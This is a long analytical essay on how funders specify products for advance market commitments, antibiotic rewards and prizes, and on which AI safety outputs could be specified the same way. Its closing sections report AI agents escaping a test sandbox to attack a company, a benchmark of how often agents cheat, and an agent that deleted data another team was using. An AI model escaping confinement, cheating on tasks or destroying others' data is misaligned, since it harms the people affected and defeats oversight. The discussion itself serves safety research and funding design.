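The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways. Before the commitment began, separate programmes had publicised the burden of pneumococcal disease, and WHO had recommended the vaccine. By March 2015, Gavi had spent $1.18 billion on the vaccine in addition to the $851 million from the commitment. Dalberg found that officials in recipient countries often did not know about the commitment, and it thought demand might have been high anyway. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment.

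They argue that the vaccine is such good value that even a small chance of speeding it up would have justified the scheme. By a rough calculation, if the commitment caused the whole difference from rotavirus, its $1.31 billion in subsidies bought each year of healthy life for about $110, leaving aside the other costs of vaccination. If it caused a tenth of the difference, each year cost about $1,100, which is no longer an obvious bargain in the poorest countries. However, some of the subsidy probably replaced money that Gavi would otherwise have spent on the same doses, so the extra cost was lower. The case for the commitment is reasonable, but it depends on an effect that nobody has measured well.

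The donors specified the vaccine more carefully than they specified the purpose of the commitment. Their first objective was to "accelerate the development" of suitable vaccines, and Dalberg points out that this could mean finishing existing candidates sooner, encouraging new ones, or both. The aims also conflicted. UNICEF held back part of the early contracts to attract a third manufacturer, so GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer expanded less than they might have. Shortages then delayed the vaccine's introduction in several countries, years before the third manufacturer arrived. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, credits the commitment with increasing supply but says it failed to meet all of its objectives.

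### Near and distant products

The pilot tested the idea on products that were nearly finished. Synflorix and Prevenar 13 were already in phase 3 trials when the drafters completed the profile. Both contained serotypes 1, 5 and 14, and the drafters could use them to judge what was achievable. They set the minimum below what either vaccine offered, which left room for simpler rivals. But they never had to describe a product that nobody knew how to make, and anyone copying the commitment for AI safety might have to.

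In the model of Kremer and colleagues, the best contract depends heavily on how far the product is from completion. Near completion, the firm has already paid for most of the research, and the donor mainly needs it to build a large enough factory. Details such as how the subsidy is tied to promised supply then matter a great deal. The firm also knows its production costs better than the donor does, so the donor may have to overpay.

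For a distant product, the firm must first decide whether to start the research, so the total reward matters more than how it is divided among doses. Even the simple fund that added no capacity in the earlier example can be useful, because it raises the profit from having a vaccine to sell. Neither side yet knows the production costs, which in some cases makes a distant product cheaper for the donor, even after paying for the research.

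But the terms become much harder to specify, because the donor cannot foresee every way a vaccine might meet the wording and still be useless. If the donor reserved the right to interpret the terms strictly, the hold-up problem would return.

In the model, a donor may accept even a useless product. Suppose $1 billion sits in an account that can pay only for a qualifying vaccine, and a firm offers one that meets the written requirements but does nothing. If the donor refuses, the money stays locked up, so both sides gain by splitting it. With equal bargaining power, the firm gets $500 million without doing any research. A firm that invents a working vaccine gets the same $500 million from the fund, on top of what it could earn anyway, so the fund adds no incentive to do the research.

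Requiring the recipient country to pay even a few cents a dose changes this. The country then has no reason to order a useless vaccine, so the firm earns nothing from the fund unless it does the research. Kremer and colleagues call this co-payment a "kill switch". It works only if the country can tell that the vaccine is bad. A health ministry would notice that a vaccine needs ten doses, but it might take years to discover that a malaria vaccine only postpones deaths.

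### Could anyone have specified a malaria vaccine in 2005?

The original idea was for products that were still far from ready. *Making Markets for Vaccines* (Levine, Kremer and Albright, 2005) presented the proposal of a working group at the Center for Global Development. The Center's *Structure and arrangements* gives an example in which sponsors would guarantee $15 per treatment for the first 200 million treatments, with the recipient country paying $1 of the $15. That would create a $3 billion market for a vaccine that did not yet exist.

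Two of the group's 24 members declined to sign, according to the Center for Global Development. Donald Light objected to the concept and the analysis, and Jon Andrus of the Pan American Health Organization worried that middle-income countries would be left out.

Critics also doubted that anyone could write the terms so early. From 2005 onwards, the problems economists raised included the need to identify a product's requirements, price and quantity in advance, according to a literature review on the website Knowledge Portal. A malaria vaccine, for example, might prevent infection or only severe illness, and it might protect for one year or for ten. Nobody knows which combinations are possible before large trials. A demanding profile could exclude the first useful vaccine, while a lax one could spend the fund on a poor vaccine and leave nothing for a better one that arrived later.

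If the donors left the terms open instead, someone would have to settle them afterwards. In a 2005 letter reproduced by the Center for Global Development, a critic argued that commitments for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis vaccines would amount to committees controlling large pots of public money and deciding who got it long after companies had invested. This is the hold-up problem again, with a committee in the buyer's position.

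The designers answered that they would specify what the vaccine must achieve and leave the technology to the developers, and that an independent committee would judge the results. Owen Barder, replying for the Center for Global Development, said that a better vaccine could still enter the market after the first because the scheme was not a winner-takes-all prize. The proposal also included draft terms for legally enforceable contracts.

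The answer about later vaccines is convincing as long as some of the subsidy remains when they arrive. The answer about contracts is only partly convincing. A court can make donors pay for a vaccine that meets the terms, but it cannot help them predict which terms a good malaria vaccine could meet. Specifying outputs helps, because a required fall in severe malaria would apply to any technology. The donors would still have to choose how large the fall must be, how long it must last and in which children, and only trials can show what a vaccine can achieve on each of these. If the terms could only be made easier, setting them too high at first would do less harm, provided firms trusted the committee to relax them.

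The pneumococcal profile did include one type of product that was still far from market, vaccines based on proteins that many pneumococci share. These might have avoided the need to match serotypes, but in 2008 only one had entered even early trials in adults. The drafters made such vaccines potentially eligible and said that their public health benefit should at least equal that of the existing type. They postponed the detailed criteria until the candidates had progressed, partly because nobody had settled how to compare their efficacy with a licensed vaccine's. A company working on a protein vaccine therefore knew that donors were interested but could not check whether its candidate would qualify, and the promise never to tighten the terms gave it little assurance because those criteria had not been written.

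## Lists, scores and prize criteria as conditions for reward

Governments that reward antibiotics usually rely on criteria shorter than the pneumococcal profile, such as a legal category or a list of bacteria, or they ask experts to score each drug. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of 28 pull incentives, 20 of them in operation. It sorted those 20 into nine groups, all of which required a drug to meet a high-priority medical need. Six also considered how well the drug worked compared with other treatments, and only four considered whether it was innovative.

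### A category that most antibiotics can meet

Under the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012, a new antibiotic in the United States gets five extra years of market exclusivity if the FDA has designated it a "qualified infectious disease product". *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers* quotes the definition, which covers antibacterial and antifungal drugs for human use that are "intended to treat serious or life-threatening infections". The Act mentions infections caused by resistant microbes or by microbes on an official list, but read literally, it gives these only as examples.

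The list hardly narrows the category. Its 21 entries are species or larger groups, with no mention of resistance, so a drug for *Staphylococcus aureus* can qualify even if older antibiotics cure most of the infections it treats. The list also includes *Campylobacter* and *Helicobacter pylori*, which WHO removed from its own list in 2024.

The word "intended" makes the test even easier to pass, because a company can obtain the designation before its trials are finished. The drug must then win approval, but it need not be better than existing treatments. Between July 2012 and September 2017, FDA granted 147 designations, about 74 of them for novel drugs, and approved 12 products. FDA generally calls a drug novel if it has not approved the active ingredient before, so novel drugs can include new members of old classes. One example is contezolid, which FDA designated in 2023, according to *Antimicrobial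 Resistance*. China had approved it two years earlier, and it belongs to the oxazolidinones, a class doctors have used since 2000. FDA also designated both lefamulin and sulbactam–durlobactam, so the label does not help a funder choose between a new class with modest uses and an old class that treats a critical pathogen.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* objects that companies receive the extra exclusivity without evidence that their drugs help patients when existing treatments fail. Other agencies have since added financial rewards for the designation. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays hospitals extra for some new technologies, normally only if they offer a substantial clinical improvement. Anderson and colleagues report that designated antibiotics have been exempt from this requirement since the 2021 financial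 year. For these drugs, Medicare therefore relies on FDA's judgement of what the drug is for instead of assessing how much it helps.

The Act may have had little to do with the first approvals because, according to Clinical Trials Arena, dalbavancin, oritavancin and tedizolid were already in late-stage development when Congress passed it. Some companies were also unsure how to use the scheme, despite its breadth. *Antibiotics* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, recommended that FDA write guidance on the designation. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reported that half of the ten drugmakers GAO interviewed wanted this guidance.

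The Act's loose test probably does limited damage, because extra years of exclusivity are worth little to a drug that sells little. If Congress attached the same test to a lump sum of several hundred million dollars, rewarding one more oxazolidinone would be an expensive mistake.

### A list of diseases and an old drug

The owner of a priority review voucher can have FDA review one drug in about six months instead of ten, or can sell the voucher. Since 2007, FDA has awarded vouchers to companies that win approval for a drug against a tropical disease on an official list. The original rule also required the drug to contain an active ingredient that FDA had never approved. Both conditions are easy to check, but neither depends on whether patients in other countries already use the drug.

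Miltefosine treats leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease spread by sandflies. Public money helped pay for its development, and India approved it in 2002. Paladin, a Canadian company, bought the drug for about $8.5 million and applied for US approval, which the FDA granted in March 2014. The voucher awarded for that approval went to Knight Therapeutics, a new company run by Paladin's former chief executive, which sold it for $125 million. Médecins Sans Frontières and DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases, protested that patients still did not have secure access to the drug.

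FDA applied the rule correctly. Congress wanted to encourage new medicines, but its test for novelty was whether the ingredient was new to FDA, so a drug that doctors had prescribed for over a decade qualified. The approval had some value for the few Americans who catch leishmaniasis, but it is hard to argue that this was worth $125 million. The company did not have to supply the drug to the countries where most patients live.

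Congress tightened the rule in 2017. An application must now include at least one new clinical study that the applicant ran or sponsored and that is essential to the approval. The applicant must also declare that it did not submit the study to regulators in India, Brazil, Thailand and some other countries before 27 September 2007, when the voucher scheme became law. Studies that supported miltefosine's Indian approval in 2002 would fail this test. But a company could still earn a voucher for a drug that India approved in 2010 if it had sponsored the essential study itself.

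Rethink Priorities' *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (2023) considered going further and excluding every drug already on sale abroad, but found this less promising than requiring companies to plan for patients' access or linking a voucher's value to the drug's social value. An exclusion could also do harm, because a company with a good new drug would have a reason to wait for FDA approval before launching it in the countries that need it most.

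Sweden's pilot scheme guaranteed companies a yearly revenue for keeping important antibiotics available. To qualify, a drug needed European approval, proven efficacy against at least one of three carbapenem-resistant bacteria, and safety comparable to that of β-lactams, the family that includes penicillin. It also needed approval either for patients with few other options or for at least two of three named types of infection. Five drugs earned contracts, including intravenous fosfomycin, an old antibiotic that no company had previously marketed in Sweden in that form. Paying for an old drug was a success for this scheme because it was meant to secure supplies, but it would count as a failure if the aim were to create new drugs.

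### Estimating the health gained

England first ran a pilot that tried to base payment on a direct estimate of each drug's value. Companies could enter an antimicrobial launched in the UK between 2017 and 2019 if it was active against at least one pathogen on WHO's list, according to NHS England's *Provision of an Existing Antimicrobial to the NHS in England*. The two drugs chosen were Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol. NICE, the agency that advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth their cost, then estimated how many quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) the two drugs would provide. One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in poorer health.

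The modellers had few trials in resistant infections, so they started from laboratory data on which strains each drug stops and relied partly on expert opinion to convert those data into patients' outcomes. They then needed a forecast of resistance to estimate how many patients would benefit over 20 years. Their results ranged from about 900 to 3,600 QALYs for cefiderocol and from about 500 to 2,300 for ceftazidime–avibactam. NICE's committee thought the models left out important benefits, and settled on roughly 16,000 and 9,000 QALYs respectively.

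These differences were large enough to change the decision. NHS England had capped the fee at £10 million a year for each drug, or £100 million over a ten-year contract. At £20,000 per QALY, a threshold NICE commonly used, the full fee would be good value if the drug provided at least 5,000 QALYs. Both modelled ranges are below that number, and both of the committee's figures are above it. The case for paying the full fee therefore depended on benefits that the models had not measured, such as the value of holding a working drug in reserve in case others fail. Those benefits are real, but their size is uncertain. In a later trial, cefiderocol saved no more lives than other treatments, which gives some reason to doubt the higher figure, although such a trial cannot measure the value of a reserve.

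In 2022, both companies received contracts worth up to £10 million a year. Because of the cap, cefiderocol earned no more than ceftazidime–avibactam, even though the committee thought it was worth nearly twice as much. NICE and NHS England then replaced the QALY estimates with a simpler points system.

### Seventeen criteria and a points total

The consultation version of NHS England's *Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023) lists 17 criteria in three categories. Clinical experts chose the criterion they thought most important, rated the others against it and agreed on final weights at a workshop. A drug can score up to 100 points on each criterion, and its weighted total is also out of 100. The table applies the draft weights to an invented drug that treats carbapenem-resistant *Acinetobacter baumannii* and comes from an old class.

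| Category | Weight | Ratings of the invented drug | Category score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and unmet need | 45% | One critical pathogen (32); one type of carbapenem resistance (26); high UK need (100); non-inferior in resistant infections (60) | 54.6 | 24.6 |
| Pharmacological benefit | 25% | Old class (0); old target (0); reaches the infection (85); some cross-resistance within its class (70); resistance seen only in the laboratory (75); narrow spectrum (100) | 53.9 | 13.5 |
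| Health system benefit | 30% | Uncommon serious side effects (80); no drug interactions (100); given by drip on a ward (45); four doses a day (0); needs preparation (45); no monitoring (100); same hospital stay (30) | 55.6 | 16.7 |
| Total | 100% | | | About 55 |

The total score determines the yearly fee. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, a guide to the commercial terms, sets England's share at £5 million for a score in the 50s, £10 million in the 60s, £15 million in the 70s and £20 million for 80 or more. A drug that scores below 50 gets no contract. The invented drug would earn £5 million a year, for up to 15 years if NHS England kept renewing the contract.

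That result depends on how an expert panel convened by NICE rates the evidence. Reasonable experts might disagree about ATTACK, the sulbactam–durlobactam trial, which was too small to show whether the drug saves lives. If the panel decided the trial was too weak to count, the drug would lose almost seven points, fall to 48 and earn nothing. If the panel accepted that the drug was superior on a main outcome and shortened hospital stays, it would score 63 and earn £10 million.

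The score nevertheless reflects a drug's value much better than the GAIN category does. It gives separate points for activity against metallo-β-lactamases, which WHO's list leaves out. Novelty adds to the total, but a drug from an old class can still qualify. NHS England also handles missing data on cross-resistance well. Companies must submit results from the UK's public health laboratories or get no points on that criterion, so they gain nothing by withholding an unfavourable result.

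Adding up points can also favour a drug that acts against more pathogens over one that acts against higher-priority ones. The draft counts the three highest-scoring pathogens that a drug acts against. A drug for resistant gonorrhoea, *S. aureus* and *Salmonella*, all in the high tier of WHO's 2017 list, would get 76 points on this criterion. A drug that works only against resistant Enterobacterales and *A. baumannii*, both in the critical tier, would get 68. Most doctors treating otherwise untreatable infections would probably prefer the second drug. Other criteria might correct the ranking, and NHS England can restrict a tender to critical pathogens, but a developer cannot know years in advance whether it will.

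NHS England reviews the criteria, fees and thresholds before each tender. It can also move a drug to a lower band during a contract, or end the contract if the drug's value to the NHS no longer justifies it. These powers let the NHS stop paying for a drug that resistance has made useless, but they also expose companies to the hold-up problem that the pneumococcal donors avoided by promising never to tighten their terms. The Office of Health Economics' *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* shows how much work it takes to predict a payment under such a system. Its researchers interviewed five clinical experts and invented five realistic antibiotics to see how they would score.

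### A prize for a diagnostic test

In 2014 the UK innovation charity Nesta opened the Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance, which offered £8 million for a diagnostic test that would help health workers decide on the spot whether a patient needed an antibiotic and, if so, which one. The test had to be accurate, affordable, rapid, safe, easy to use anywhere in the world and possible to manufacture at scale. It also had to be needed, meaning it would make a real difference to how people use antibiotics.

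A laboratory can measure a test's accuracy and speed, but a panel had to judge whether the test was needed. Without that criterion, a team could have won with an excellent test for an infection that doctors rarely see. But the criterion also meant that a team could meet every measurable target and still lose, as happened in the XPRIZE contest whose entrants failed a subjective round.

The organisers expected a winner within five years, but they had to extend the deadline and did not award the prize until June 2024. The winner was Sysmex Astrego, whose machine detects bacteria in a urine sample in about 15 minutes and shows within 45 minutes which of five common antibiotics will stop them. The rules at the launch required a result within 30 minutes, so the organisers accepted a slower answer on the choice of drug. That was probably sensible, since a patient can wait another quarter of an hour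 and a strict limit would have excluded a useful product. However, it may have been unfair to any team that had already abandoned a 40-minute test because of the limit.

The prize specified the kind of decision a test should improve but not the infection, so urinary, chest and throat infections were all possible targets. This made the prize easier to win but made it harder for the funder to predict what kind of test would win. The winning test is for bladder infections in women, whereas doctors in general practice prescribe more antibiotics for coughs and sore throats. The criteria also didn't require anyone to buy the test. Its effect on antibiotic use depends on whether clinics pay for the machine and whether doctors wait for the result.

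### The new EU definition and the PASTEUR Act

The European Union has just adopted a reward that also combines a written test with expert judgement. A company that develops a "priority antimicrobial" can receive a voucher for an extra year of data protection. It can use the voucher for one of its own products or sell it. The law enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package* (2026) explains that the voucher rules apply immediately, while most other provisions have a two-year transition.

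Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026) quotes the agreed definition. The drug must address an organism resistant to multiple drugs, and the data must "demonstrate a significant clinical benefit with regard to antimicrobial resistance". The drug must also either work in a distinctly different way from every antimicrobial authorised in the EU or contain a new active substance that addresses a serious or life-threatening infection.

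The second option is easy to meet, because most new antibiotics contain a new active substance and treat serious infections. A combination of an old drug and a new partner, like sulbactam–durlobactam, could qualify, although it meets none of WHO's four innovation criteria. Selection will therefore depend mostly on what counts as a "significant clinical benefit". The European Medicines Agency will assess this and the European Commission will decide. *The role of drug regulatory authorities and health technology assessment agencies* found that the European agency and FDA do not always define terms such as "novelty" and "unmet medical need" in their work on antibiotics. If the agency leaves "significant" undefined too, companies will have to infer its meaning from the first few decisions.

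Lawmakers made the definition stricter in some ways during the negotiations. Managing IP's *European Commission proposes transferable data exclusivity vouchers* describes the Commission's original draft, which did not limit the reward to drugs for multidrug-resistant organisms and listed a new class of antimicrobial as one way to qualify. The final text also requires companies to apply for European approval within 180 days of their first application elsewhere. This requirement would have excluded miltefosine, whose owners applied to FDA long after its approval in India. Applicants must also show that they can supply enough of the drug for the EU, though Crowell & Moring note that the final text leaves out Parliament's proposal to make them ensure that supply.

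A developer also cannot tell from the definition whether a voucher will still be available when its product is ready. The EU will stop awarding vouchers after five, or after 15 years if that comes first, unless lawmakers extend the scheme. A company could meet every condition and get nothing because five others finished sooner. Hogan Lovells advises companies to watch their competitors' progress once the Commission has granted several vouchers.

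The PASTEUR Act, a bill before the US Congress in several versions since 2020, would pay yearly fees for "critical need" antimicrobials. The 2023 version sets out how officials would choose the drugs but leaves most of the criteria to later regulations. Health officials would list the infections that most need new drugs, considering unmet need and the government's reports on resistance. They would also decide which characteristics to favour and how much each should add to the payment, so the system would be closer to the UK score than to the GAIN category. Until officials wrote the regulations, a company could tell what kind of drug the government wanted but could not calculate its reward. Anderson and colleagues found the same problem across the eight incentives that governments have proposed or are developing, whose criteria were either unpublished or still liable to change.

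### Predictable tests and accurate scores

Italy has shown that a fixed test can work quickly. Since 2025 it has reserved up to €100 million a year for antibiotics that WHO classifies as "Reserve" (drugs of last resort) or that target a pathogen on its priority list. A drug must also treat multidrug-resistant infections and still have patent or data protection. Anderson and colleagues report that the scheme was running within a few months and that nine drugs had qualified by January 2026.

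The UK published its tender in August 2024 and expected the procurement to take six to eight months. In June 2026, the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that the panel was still assessing the drugs (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). A government report in December confirmed that the contracts would start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). Scoring may not explain the whole delay, since four nations were buying together under a new system. But a small company with one drug and enough cash for a year could fail during such a delay.

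Italy's test is fast, but a drug for the hardest-to-treat strains and a drug for easier ones can both pass it, so officials have to distinguish between them later, when they negotiate the price. Anderson and colleagues suggest a compromise in which every country applies a few essential criteria and those with more capacity add others. One member of the team works for NICE and another for Shionogi, so they know the UK scheme well but have an interest in how others judge it.

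A simple example shows when scoring drugs works better than a fixed test. Suppose a funder pays $300 million for any drug that passes. A minor variation on an old antibiotic costs $150 million to develop, including the cost of failures, and a new one costs $350 million. The company would make $150 million on the variation and lose $50 million on the new drug, so it develops the variation. Now suppose an expert panel pays $100 million for a variation and $500 million for a new drug. The new drug becomes the better project if the company trusts the panel to recognise it. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the panel will misjudge the drug and pay only $100 million, the expected reward is $300 million, and neither project is worth starting. The company would need to be 62.5% confident in the panel to break even (0.625 × 500 + 0.375 × 100 = 350), and more confident if its investors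 dislike risk.

EFPIA's *Strengthening incentives for novel antimicrobials in the EU General Pharmaceutical Legislation* (2025), a paper from the trade association for European drug companies, calls for "predictable and meaningfully sized" rewards. A funder should take the request seriously, but companies also benefit from tests that are easy to pass.

Funders can make a score more predictable without making it cruder. Under the UK's four bands, a single point can change the fee by £5 million a year. A fee that rose by £500,000 for each point above 50 would still run from £5 million at 50 to £20 million at 80, but a small disagreement among the experts would change a company's income much less. The fee would still jump from nothing to £5 million at the minimum score of 50. NHS England also plans to publish the scores and the panel's reasons after it awards contracts, which should help later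 applicants. It could also let a company choose to be scored on the criteria that were in force when its final trials began.

About two-thirds of the weight in the UK's draft score goes to criteria a company can largely check for itself, such as laboratory results, doses per day and known side effects. The panel has more to interpret in the remaining third, which covers unmet need, the strength of the trial evidence, effects on hospital stays and damage to helpful bacteria. NHS England can make this much of its score checkable because microbiologists already have agreed breakpoints, regulators require standard product information, and a public laboratory can test for cross-resistance.

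## Which AI safety outputs could be given a profile

AI safety has no equivalent of WHO's priority list. The nearest substitutes are a survey in which specialists scored research areas, an international statement of priorities, and a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

### Agendas and rankings

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a scored list. It divides technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate them, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about an area. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years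 would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow came first with a score of 21.25. Tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and similar behaviour scored 20.19. This order is fragile because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three strongly agreed. If one of them had merely agreed, the area would have scored 19.8 (4.67 × 4.25) and come third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Two of the 15 areas in the published top list have average tractability ratings below 4, the minimum O'Brien and colleagues set for inclusion. The survey is fair evidence that specialists value tests of dangerous abilities,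 but it can't support a payment that depends on an area's exact rank.

WHO's method guards against experts favouring their own fields, a bias that the survey by O'Brien and colleagues could not avoid. WHO's survey asked about imaginary bacteria, and WHO rated real ones largely from data. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked people to rate real research areas directly. They recruited mainly people who had written leading papers in those areas and encouraged them to rate only what they knew well. An expert on monitoring AI agents knows the subject well, but probably took it up because it seemed important and would gain if funders agreed. O'Brien and colleagues had no easy alternative, because there are no death rates to compare for catastrophes that have not happened.

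Tractability also matters more for grants than for a pull mechanism. Under a pull mechanism the funder owes nothing if everyone fails, so difficulty is a weaker reason to leave a problem off the list. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and what they can do with it, scored 4.75 for importance, the same as tests for deception, but only 2.75 for tractability, so the product of its two scores is about 13. A funder paying on delivery might place it near the top, though the reward would have to be large enough to draw firms to a hard problem.

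The international statement of research priorities does not rank them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its drafters combined earlier agendas from companies, governments and academics, then revised the text over several rounds of comments to keep the points of broad agreement. A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which groups the priorities by risk, such as cyber attacks or harm to children, but does not score them against each other. A funder with enough money for one reward could not use it to choose between them. It is more useful for deciding what kind of help each problem needs. For child sexual abuse material and fake nude images, Bengio and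 colleagues describe the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacle as getting companies to adopt common standards, which is a reason to pay for adoption instead of invention.

UK AISI's Alignment Project ranked proposals. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team quality, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The selection criteria suit push funding, where the funder chooses which researchers to back. They are less useful for writing a specification, because a strong team can propose excellent work on a moderately important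 problem, and an important problem that nobody applied to work on will not appear among the funded projects.

A list closer to WHO's could keep the rating of problems separate from the weighting of criteria. One team would rate each problem on countable measures such as reported incidents, the share of leading AI developers that already use a safeguard, and the time attackers need to break it. Specialists would then set the weights by comparing hypothetical problems. The list would need frequent revision. The Singapore Consensus added a fourth main area, society's resilience to AI failures and misuse, after a year, whereas WHO took seven years to update its list of bacteria. Developers of safety outputs would therefore need a guarantee that their work stays eligible when the list changes, even more than antibiotic companies do.

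### Sorting outputs by how to check them

Like the pathogen list, such a ranking would identify which problem to work on without specifying what to deliver. The table compares six kinds of AI safety output against the three requirements for a promise to pay.

| Output | How to check it | Can a funder specify it? | Can a third party verify it? | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Proof-checking software, and experts who read the theorem | Yes, if experts write the formal statement first | Yes, and quickly | Small for mathematics, often large for a real AI system |
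| Hardware or security device | Measurements and attempted break-ins | Mostly | Yes, for known attacks | Moderate, because attackers invent new methods |
| Detection tool | Score on planted-flaw models | Yes | Yes, with secret test models | Uncertain, because planted flaws may differ from natural ones |
| Standing measurement of behaviour | Repeated tests and an audit of the tester | Yes | Partly, because test items must stay secret | Moderate |
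| Training method | Apply it to a model and attack the result | For narrow aims | Yes, at some expense | Moderate to large |
| Argument or research agenda | Expert opinion | No | Only by judgement | Unknown |

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called a kernel then checks that each step follows from the ones before, so no judge has to work through the argument. Ordinary written proofs take much longer to assess. When an OpenAI model attempted ten research problems in February, its proofs were hard to verify without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

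In AI safety, a proof might show that the software confining an AI agent never lets certain data out. UK AISI quotes two of the Alignment Project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, to support seeking provable guarantees of alignment.

A recent result in physics shows what people still have to check after the kernel has accepted a proof. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the force that binds quarks together, and mathematicians had long wanted a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense. In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced one and checked it in Lean, and five physicists then reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the computer settled whether the proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". An earlier statement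 by Douglas and colleagues describes the review as comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

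In effect, OpenAI had written its own eligibility rule after doing the work. A funder could reverse the order by asking experts to write the formal theorem, publishing it for criticism, and then promising to pay for any proof that Lean accepts. The experts would do their work before the reward opened, and claimants would have little reason to worry about unfair judging. The funder would still need a rule for sharing the money when one team builds on another's ideas, because Lean cannot determine who deserves the credit.

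Small errors in a formal statement can make it worthless. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a condition that the sum of two primes minus the target must equal zero, rather than that the sum must equal the target. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers turns any negative result into zero, so 3 + 3 passes for a target of 20 because 6 − 20 counts as 0. Six proof-checking kernels accepted a proof of this flawed statement. In an exact check of 999,998 targets, 3 and 3 gave the right sum for only one. A careful reader would catch this flaw in a one-line statement but might miss it among several hundred definitions.

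A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation requires. This is a worst-case result, and experts can still resolve many particular ambiguities. The mismatch matters a good deal to a funder who is paying for an explanation that people can learn from, but little to one who wants to know whether a formally stated theorem is true, since Lean has checked that.

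Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code. The post recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically. Lean has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its kernel. A contract could address most of these problems by naming the kernels, the permitted axioms and the software version.

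The larger difficulty for AI safety is that an output can meet its profile without providing the safety the profile was meant to secure. For example, a proof that an agent's software cannot send a file to an outside address covers only the software as the theorem describes it. The file could still leak through a fault in the chip or an employee whom the agent persuades to copy it.

### Devices that keep models in and thieves out

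Engineers can measure how well some security products perform. Suppose a device limits the data leaving a computing centre to one gigabyte a day. A thief would need 1,000 days to send out a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, take up 1,000 gigabytes. An engineer could check the limit in an afternoon. A funder would also want to know whether a thief could compress the weights, use another cable or walk out with a disk, and would have to hire people to try.

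AI agents can also be attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July escaped a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept them offline, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have stayed isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If 300 attempts to escape a sandbox all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That estimate doesn't cover an agent that looks for weaknesses, because it will try other methods and needs only one to work. A profile should therefore require tests by attackers who can study the device and adapt, and it should state how much time and money they get.

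Specialists are unsure which devices to ask for. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, three of the ten topics that respondents disagreed about most were in hardware and infrastructure security. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a model and its data while they are in use, scored 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes lasting two to five years. A funder could give grants for several designs and promise to buy one that passes a fixed test. Vaccine makers have received both grants and purchase commitments.

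### Measuring how often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its tests. It covers 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, including one for how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The 20 models tested scored from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

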